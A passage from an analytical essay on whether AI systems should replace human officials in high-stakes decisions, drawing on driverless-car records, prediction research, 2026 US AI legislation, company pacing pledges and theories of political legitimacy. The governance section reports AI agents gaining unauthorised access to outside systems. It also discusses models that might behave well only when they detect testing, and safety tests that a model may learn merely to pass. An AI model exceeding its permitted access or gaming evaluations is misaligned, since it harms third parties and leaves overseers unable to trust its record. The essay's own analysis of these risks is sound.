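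The changes did not solve the problem. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, and by the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

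Waymo says these incidents in November caused no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not have changed its injury rate even if the comparison had included freeways. Entering a closed road is a dangerous mistake even if the driver happens to hit nobody, much as a false missile warning is dangerous even if an officer catches it.

The cars also share their software, so they tend to share its faults. If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a road closure on a given day, about ten will do so on a typical day. If 1,000 identical cars have a 1 per cent chance each day of meeting conditions that fool all of them, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 go wrong together. Both groups average ten errors a day, but an emergency service could cope far more easily with about ten errors each day than with 1,000 at once.

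Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software also make the average harder to interpret. Waymo combines the miles driven by every version because splitting them would leave too few for each to produce reliable statistics. Its newest software may be better than the average or may contain a new fault. Reimer added that remote staff help the cars in difficult situations, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together.

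### Formulas and clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared predictions based on expert judgement with predictions from a formula that combined a few facts in a fixed way. The predictions covered outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would respond to treatment. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly every study.

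William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2000 with 136 studies of medicine and psychology. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. It was clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clearly less accurate in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The experts did worse relative to mechanical prediction when they had interviewed the person.

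One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, whereas a doctor may weigh the same symptom differently from one day to the next. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built statistical models of individual clinicians' judgements and found that the models usually predicted patients' diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. The models contained no extra knowledge, but they applied the clinicians' usual reasoning every time.

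Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Meehl warned that experts think they have found such exceptions too often, and make good predictions worse by overruling the formula. In a nuclear crisis, though, the decisive fact may well be one that appears in no earlier case, and there is no long record showing how often officials are right to make exceptions.

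### Bail and the missing outcomes

Judges in New York City decide whether defendants must wait in jail for trial. State law told them to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) describes a program trained to predict this risk from the records of more than 700,000 defendants. The researchers estimated that following the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent without increasing missed dates.

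Researchers see outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. If the program would release someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have returned to court. The judge might have noticed something worrying that isn't in the records, in which case released defendants with similar records would be a misleading comparison.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less by chance, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the program select the riskiest to jail until it was as strict as a tougher judge. The program's results were better than the tougher judge's, and the comparison didn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

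The estimate assumes that judges would follow the program. From 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consult a simpler risk score, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges may also care about things the program was not predicting, such as violence or a defendant's family. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several of these aims and still found gains, but a program that predicts missed court dates better than judges do may not make more just decisions.

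Missing outcomes are a much worse problem for nuclear warnings. Every leader who has received one has decided not to launch, so there are no leaders who launched to compare them with. Historians also cannot observe what would have happened if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites in Cuba.

### Forecasting political events

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts were hardly more accurate than someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did no better than well-read outsiders. Events the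 experts had called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time.

That is a poor record for the kind of people who advise presidents, but others have done better. In a later tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, Tetlock's team identified the first superforecasters, who were far more accurate. They tended to update their forecasts often and improved further when they worked in teams. An AI system that beat the experts of 2005 might still be less accurate than the superforecasters.

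The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that asks AI models and people to forecast events that have not yet happened, so the models cannot have read the answers. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have released much stronger models since, so superforecasters may no longer be ahead.

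Even if AI clearly beat human forecasters, we would learn little about how accurate its estimates of nuclear war are. Suppose the true chance of war is 0.1 per cent a year, and one forecaster gives that figure while another says 1 per cent. The second is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected difference in their scores on that question is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters is roughly 250 times larger. A forecaster could therefore rank first overall and still be badly wrong about the rare events that matter most.

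### Conditions for a sound comparison

| Condition | Driving | Bail | Political forecasts | Nuclear crises | Governing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many repeated cases | Millions of miles a week | Hundreds of thousands of defendants | Thousands of questions | A few dozen at most | Many small decisions, few decisive ones |
| Quick feedback | At once | Months | Days to years | Minutes for an alarm, decades for a policy | Weeks for a flawed product, unknown for misalignment |
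| Agreed outcomes | Injuries | Missed court dates, though judges have other aims | Clear if the question is precise | War, but not what counts as a good settlement | Little agreement |
| Independent errors | Mostly for people, not for a fleet | Mostly | Partly, since forecasters read the same news | No | No, since copies share faults |
| Survivable failures | Yes, for society | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

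Nuclear crises do badly on all five conditions, and they also vary more than car journeys do. The Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days and involved two leaders who exchanged letters, while the NORAD alarm of 1979 was over in minutes. An average across such different events would mean little. An enemy may also study a warning system to deceive it, whereas few people on the road try to make a driverless car crash.

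Slow feedback may be the greatest obstacle in governing AI. If a regulator approves a model that helps criminals break into computers, the harm may appear within weeks. But a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested might cause no trouble until it has far more power, so its clean record would be weak evidence of safety. When a government or company holds a model back, nobody learns whether releasing it would have done harm, just as nobody learns whether a defendant denied bail would have reoffended.

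Even if a launch of superintelligence went well, Bostrom and Häggström might still disagree about whether the risk had been worth taking, and no amount of data would settle that.

What people should do with evidence about a technology's safety depends partly on whether they could survive a failure. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument works for driving because each crash harms only a few people and engineers can correct the software afterwards. Advocates of building superintelligence soon could make the same argument, but if the first serious failure could kill everyone, there might be no chance to correct it.

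### Three thousand years without a failure

Suppose a government will trust a decision-maker, human or machine, with nuclear weapons only after a record that shows a failure rate below 0.1 per cent a year. At exactly that rate, the chance of *n* years without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower, the government needs this chance to fall to 5 per cent:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

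Ruling out an annual failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a failure. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the failure rate to be ruled out. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 years.

By the same rule, a fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is less deadly than human drivers. At three million miles a week, that takes less than a year. Nuclear-armed states cannot accumulate evidence in the same way. Nine of them could in principle collect 3,000 years of experience in about 333 years, but those years would not be independent, because a war usually involves at least two states and one state's alarm may set off another's.

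An AI system is harder to judge on its record because developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in new ways. Human institutions change more slowly, but they have only about eighty years of experience. Neither has the 3,000 years of evidence needed to pass this test, so the result depends on which one has to prove itself. Critics who demand that evidence from AI should admit that presidents lack it too, though this shows only that both are unproven.

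### Borrowing from ordinary decisions

Researchers can break a nuclear decision into parts and test people and AI systems on the parts that come up often. Countries launch more than 200 space rockets a year and test many missiles, so officers and AI systems could compete to identify each launch and predict its path. Within an hour everyone would know who was right. A system with a good record over thousands of launches would deserve to be used alongside the officers who read the sensors. A system could earn trust in the same way by forecasting events over the next few months, such as whether a government will test a missile or return to talks.

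Meehl's and Goldberg's work suggests a simpler improvement. If experts lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent, a fixed checklist that makes officers weigh the same indicators the same way each time might provide much of the benefit of a machine. Officers could also see exactly how the checklist produced the result.

The last steps, from a confirmed warning to a decision to fire, have no such record to learn from. Results from thousands of simulated crises carry over to real ones only if the simulations resemble them in the ways that matter. Success on the frequent parts of the task is also a weak guide to success on the rare ones. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A false alarm and a real attack differ far more than these two kinds of crash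 on city streets, and an AI system that was excellent at recognising false alarms might never have encountered a real attack.

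## How institutions have governed AI so far

Governments and companies have a short record of handling advanced AI, which helps test the objection that they are as unfit to build it as they are to hold nuclear weapons. Much of that record dates from after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed four cases in which its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

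### Laws and bills in the United States

In the United States, the states legislated first. California enacted a law on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws cover transparency, incident reporting and the frameworks developers use to manage serious risks.

Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had three more bills, including a ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for voting on them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

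US federal proposals for governing AI changed quickly. A June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which still aimed at uniform national rules and would have required independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September ARI (2026), a campaign group, and others told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments would fall short without binding federal standards.

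By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
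| Main demand on developers | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Meeting government safety standards |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

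The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let them ban fully automated research. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after signing, which would be autumn 2028 if the president signed the bill in spring 2027.

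Meanwhile the White House has relied on a voluntary agreement. In late September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

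Companies also try to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the government to have the power to block both releases and internal training. The backlash may have changed the company's position, or Amodei may have held this view all along.

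### Military use

Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning relying on its products could endanger national security.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

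Both sides have a reasonable argument about who should decide. The Pentagon, unlike Anthropic, answers to an elected president. But a company may refuse to supply a product for uses it thinks dangerous, and Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai more cynically describes Anthropic's limits on military use as a way to gain a market advantage by building a reputation for responsibility. Even if that is right, the designation gives other companies a reason not to ask for similar limits.

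The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, raises the question of how well the Pentagon uses AI. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven targeting system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

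Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Outdated intelligence could have misled human planners working without AI, so the strike is weak evidence about whether AI makes such mistakes more likely. The Pentagon's investigation might settle this, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by late November, nine months after the war began. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the military needs better software, slower targeting or more people to check targets.

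### What a six-week delay buys

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

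Companies have nevertheless slowed some of their work. Sam Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that, to improve safety, they slowed their reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He considers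 six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think the delay will hardly slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives their model's median estimate of the slowdown as two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

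Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay for superintelligence.

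| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60–90 days for Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The estimates both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. They also assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

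Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. If the risk from AI were 10 per cent and safety research reduced it by 10 per cent a year, 126 days of research would lower it to about 9.7 per cent, and three days would make almost no difference.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50, and he wants the car to stop.

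These criticisms are about how long a company postpones danger, but a delay can do more than postpone it. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft that would have given careless people access to the model. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for longer ones.

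Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks companies can build AI safely and fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build it first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race.

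### A ceiling on capability

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

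Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability *p* to each word that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = *e*^(−average of ln *p*)

If a language model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were choosing at random among ten words. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive for an agreement because it is a single number that companies could calculate on the same text.

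Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay below the ceiling while its models became more dangerous. It would also rely more on the task-focused training that worries Davidson. Nobody has yet found anything in AI that is as dangerous in itself as a missile and as easy to count.

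### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, about a month later, OpenAI agreed to let in staff from METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This sequence fits Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. But the White House accord had also encouraged outside review, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause of OpenAI's decision.

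Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they have close social ties to people at the companies, and Anthropic can withdraw their access. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and work for the government.

METR's published reviews are more critical than this might suggest. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Their best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and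 were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, before METR's staff had employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let it appear without redactions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

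If the risk is low because models are weak, it is unlikely to stay low, since the companies are working to make their models stronger. We can also infer little from it about whether people can control a strong model. METR's reason for its verdict therefore matters more to the argument from human failure than the verdict itself.

Outside review has already helped to expose a case of unauthorised access that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's first search of its records found three of the four cases. The company found the fourth, from January, while gathering records to share with METR in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

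Cotra thinks auditors face a more basic problem than access. Companies do not make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to disprove, and nobody has a settled method for testing whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass such tests. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own rules but cannot yet tell whether those rules are good enough.

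### Two readings of the record

One reading of this record is that AI governance is repeating the failures of nuclear governance. Rivals are racing because each fears falling behind, the Pentagon has not explained Minab, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Another reading is that institutions are learning faster this time. Companies disclosed serious incidents within months, whereas the Soviet submariners kept theirs secret for almost 40 years. Outsiders now work inside the leading companies, and Anthropic has delayed a model even though no accident forced it to.

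Nuclear history makes two of these signs of progress less encouraging. The Baruch Plan appeared only ten months after Hiroshima, so the quick arrival of three good bills is weak evidence of when control will follow. Voluntary restraint has a mixed record. Bush and Gorbachev's withdrawals of 1991 lasted for years, but the Soviet Union ended a voluntary halt to nuclear testing in 1961, less than three years after it began.

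The faster disclosure is harder to dismiss, although it covers only the incidents that companies found and chose to report. It also comes more from companies than from the military, so each reading may be right about different institutions.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) gives six principles from the committee's senior Democrat, so the party will start with a plan. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

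| What to watch in 2027 | If the old failures repeat | If institutions are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | No binding standards, or weak ones after another incident | A law that lets the government block a model, with early start dates |
| Waiting periods | Anthropic drops its wait when a rival pulls ahead | Rivals adopt waits, and the waits grow longer |
| Capability limits | Companies go on disputing the measure | They agree on several measures, and outsiders check them |
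| Outside evaluators | Critical reports lead to less access or more redactions | A critical report delays a release |
| New incidents | Victims or leaks reveal them | Developers report them within weeks |
| Minab | The findings stay secret | The Pentagon publishes them and changes its procedures |

A single result would not settle whether institutions can be trusted with advanced AI. For example, Congress might pass a strong law that nobody enforces, or a company might drop a waiting period because it had found a better safeguard.

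Neither reading does much to support building superintelligence soon. If the old failures repeat, the builders will be careless. If institutions are learning quickly, they may also learn to manage nuclear weapons better, so there is less need to hurry. Advocates can reply that a few companies may be easier to reform than nine nuclear-armed states, but the main reforms inside those companies have so far been voluntary.

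## Whether people would accept AI in place of officials

Even if an AI system made better decisions than presidents and regulators, it would still need people to obey it. Some advocates of the argument from human failure expect no difficulty with this. Macias (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, predicts that a superhuman intelligence would have "immense political legitimacy" because of its ability and impartiality.

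Legitimacy can mean a government's right to make people obey, which is what philosophers usually mean, or people's belief that it has that right, which is all that pollsters can measure. A popular dictator may lack the right even though people believe he has it.

### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a fallacy to infer "I should rule" from "I know best". In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he points out that a doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its power needs some other justification.

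Estlund requires a justification for coercion that every "qualified" point of view could accept. He doesn't define "qualified" precisely, but he excludes crazy and vicious views and includes many that are simply mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will, nobody could rightly coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope knows it. Similarly, people might reasonably doubt an AI's forecasts even if they were correct.

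He does not think fairness alone justifies democracy, since tossing a coin would be just as fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner he privately thinks is innocent, because a proper trial is fairly good at finding the truth and everyone qualified can see that. Democracy likewise has to beat chance and be the most accurate of the methods that all qualified views could accept, even if a more accurate method exists.

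Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) applies this to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people govern wisely, but argues that a reasonable critic could suspect the educated share some bias that cancels the benefit, even if the critic cannot name it. Critics of AI can point to something more definite, such as the model in Fitoussi's informal test that spared American civilians but not Chinese ones.

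Estlund's theory could allow AI to have authority. He thinks a government can have authority over people who never consented, if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. If everyone could see that an AI system reliably prevented nuclear war, refusing to accept it might be wrong. But for nuclear war, it could take thousands of years to build a record that everyone could see.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that the acceptability test would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. If he is right, reasonable doubts about an AI's wisdom would not be enough to disqualify it. *Authority and Expertise* reaches Estlund's conclusion with a different argument. Obeying an expert helps people only if they can tell what the right expert requires more reliably than they can work out the answer themselves. Citizens have reason to trust different experts, or none,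 so no expert gains authority over all of them. Citizens would be in the same position if rival AI systems gave conflicting advice in a crisis.

### A right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan's competence principle, set out in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or greatly alter their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or by someone not competent to make it.

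He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on a conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. None of these verdicts binds the defendant, even if it happens to be correct. Deciding all its other cases well doesn't make such a jury's verdict binding, because it has still wronged the defendant whose case it decided badly.

In reply to Estlund, Brennan says he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He would limit the vote to citizens who can show basic competence, perhaps by passing an exam. He concedes that reasonable people would disagree about what the exam should cover, so it would fail Estlund's test. But he thinks using such an exam is a smaller injustice than letting incompetent voters impose rulers on everyone else.

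The competence principle raises a serious objection to launch on warning. A president who picks a strike from a prepared list after seven minutes may not be deciding competently, even if earlier presidents behaved sensibly. But the principle is only a reason to take power away from unfit decision-makers, and an AI would have to meet the same standard in every decision. The models tested in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark would have trouble meeting it, because their answers often contradicted each other.

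### The judgement of the many

Estlund and Brennan both accept that some people know better than the rest. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore disputes that those people would therefore govern better. She argues that a large and varied group will usually make better decisions than a small group of the ablest people, because the ablest tend to think alike and overlook the same things.

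She draws on work by the social scientist Scott Page, including an equation for groups that estimate a number:

squared error of the group's average = average of the members' squared errors − variance of their estimates

Suppose the right answer is 10. An expert says 12, for a squared error of 4. Four other people say 4, 8, 13 and 17, and none is closer than the expert. But their average is 10.5, for a squared error of 0.25. This equals the average of their individual squared errors, 24.5, minus the variance of their answers, 24.25. Nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face or whose ideas will help, so Landemore thinks including everyone is the safest policy.

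Brennan's side can answer that voters often err in the same direction, in which case the variance is small and little of their error cancels out. A thousand copies of one AI model giving the same answer have no variance, so by the same equation none of their error cancels out.

Landemore's argument is weaker against a superintelligence. Estlund finds an earlier version of it in Aristotle, who thought that even the wisest person would usually decide better with others. Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that they would gain nothing by consulting others, and said that such a person ought to rule. Macias's superhuman adviser might fit that description on questions of fact, but people would probably still have something to tell it about what they want from their own lives.

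### Decisions nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher worries less about who is wisest than about whether people can understand what governs them. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate decisions must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

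Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each product wherever there is shelf space. This is efficient, but workers cannot find anything without the software. He fears public decisions will go the same way. If a program identifies likely tax evaders, citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just be told what it does. That is difficult when companies keep their code secret, programs derive their rules from data, and many programs interact.

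He does not want to dismantle these systems, because they can catch tax evaders and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He considers several ways of keeping people involved, including human review, but doubts that any would be enough alone.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of rulers' duties to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. This is a fair criticism of Danaher's argument, but citizens may find it a poor reason to accept rule by algorithms.

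A president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is also opaque, because nobody can make the president explain a launch order before the missiles leave. Danaher's standard therefore counts against this arrangement as well as against a machine that replaced the president.

### When no one may be left to judge

Most ways of holding rulers to account work after they have acted. Voters remove a bad government, courts try its members, and inquiries publish what went wrong. A nuclear war might kill most of the voters, and an existential catastrophe could leave nobody to hold an inquiry. The usual remedy for a faulty AI, which is to shut it down and retrain it, also requires survivors. People therefore have to control decisions like these beforehand, by settling who may decide and within what limits.

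The four positions conflict most sharply here. Suppose the present arrangements carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war and an AI would halve it, though nobody could explain how. Over a century, the chance of war would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. Under Brennan's principle, people would have a strong complaint against keeping the present arrangements, because they are more dangerous. Danaher would object that no one could follow or contest the AI's decisions. Estlund accepts some loss of accuracy for the sake of a procedure people can accept, but his examples are mostly laws and verdicts, which a later vote or appeal can often correct. Nuclear war can't be undone in this way, so the same loss of accuracy would do much more harm.

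The same finality is a reason to be cautious about the AI, since its tests might have missed a flaw. Landemore's approach can't help in the seven minutes before a launch, but it suits earlier decisions that large groups have time to debate, such as whether to keep launch on warning or to build superintelligence at all. The people of later centuries, who have the most to lose from extinction, still could not take part.

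### What people tell pollsters

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, runs the Global Dialogues, online sessions in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI. The headline result in the project's *How the World Lives with AI* is that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the result differently, reporting that 58 per cent trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trust elected officials to do so. These look like answers to separate questions, in which case some of the 58 per cent may trust officials just as much.

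The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the global public thinks AI could make better decisions on its behalf than government representatives. But only about 38 per cent agreed with this in the project's pooled figures from three rounds in 2025.

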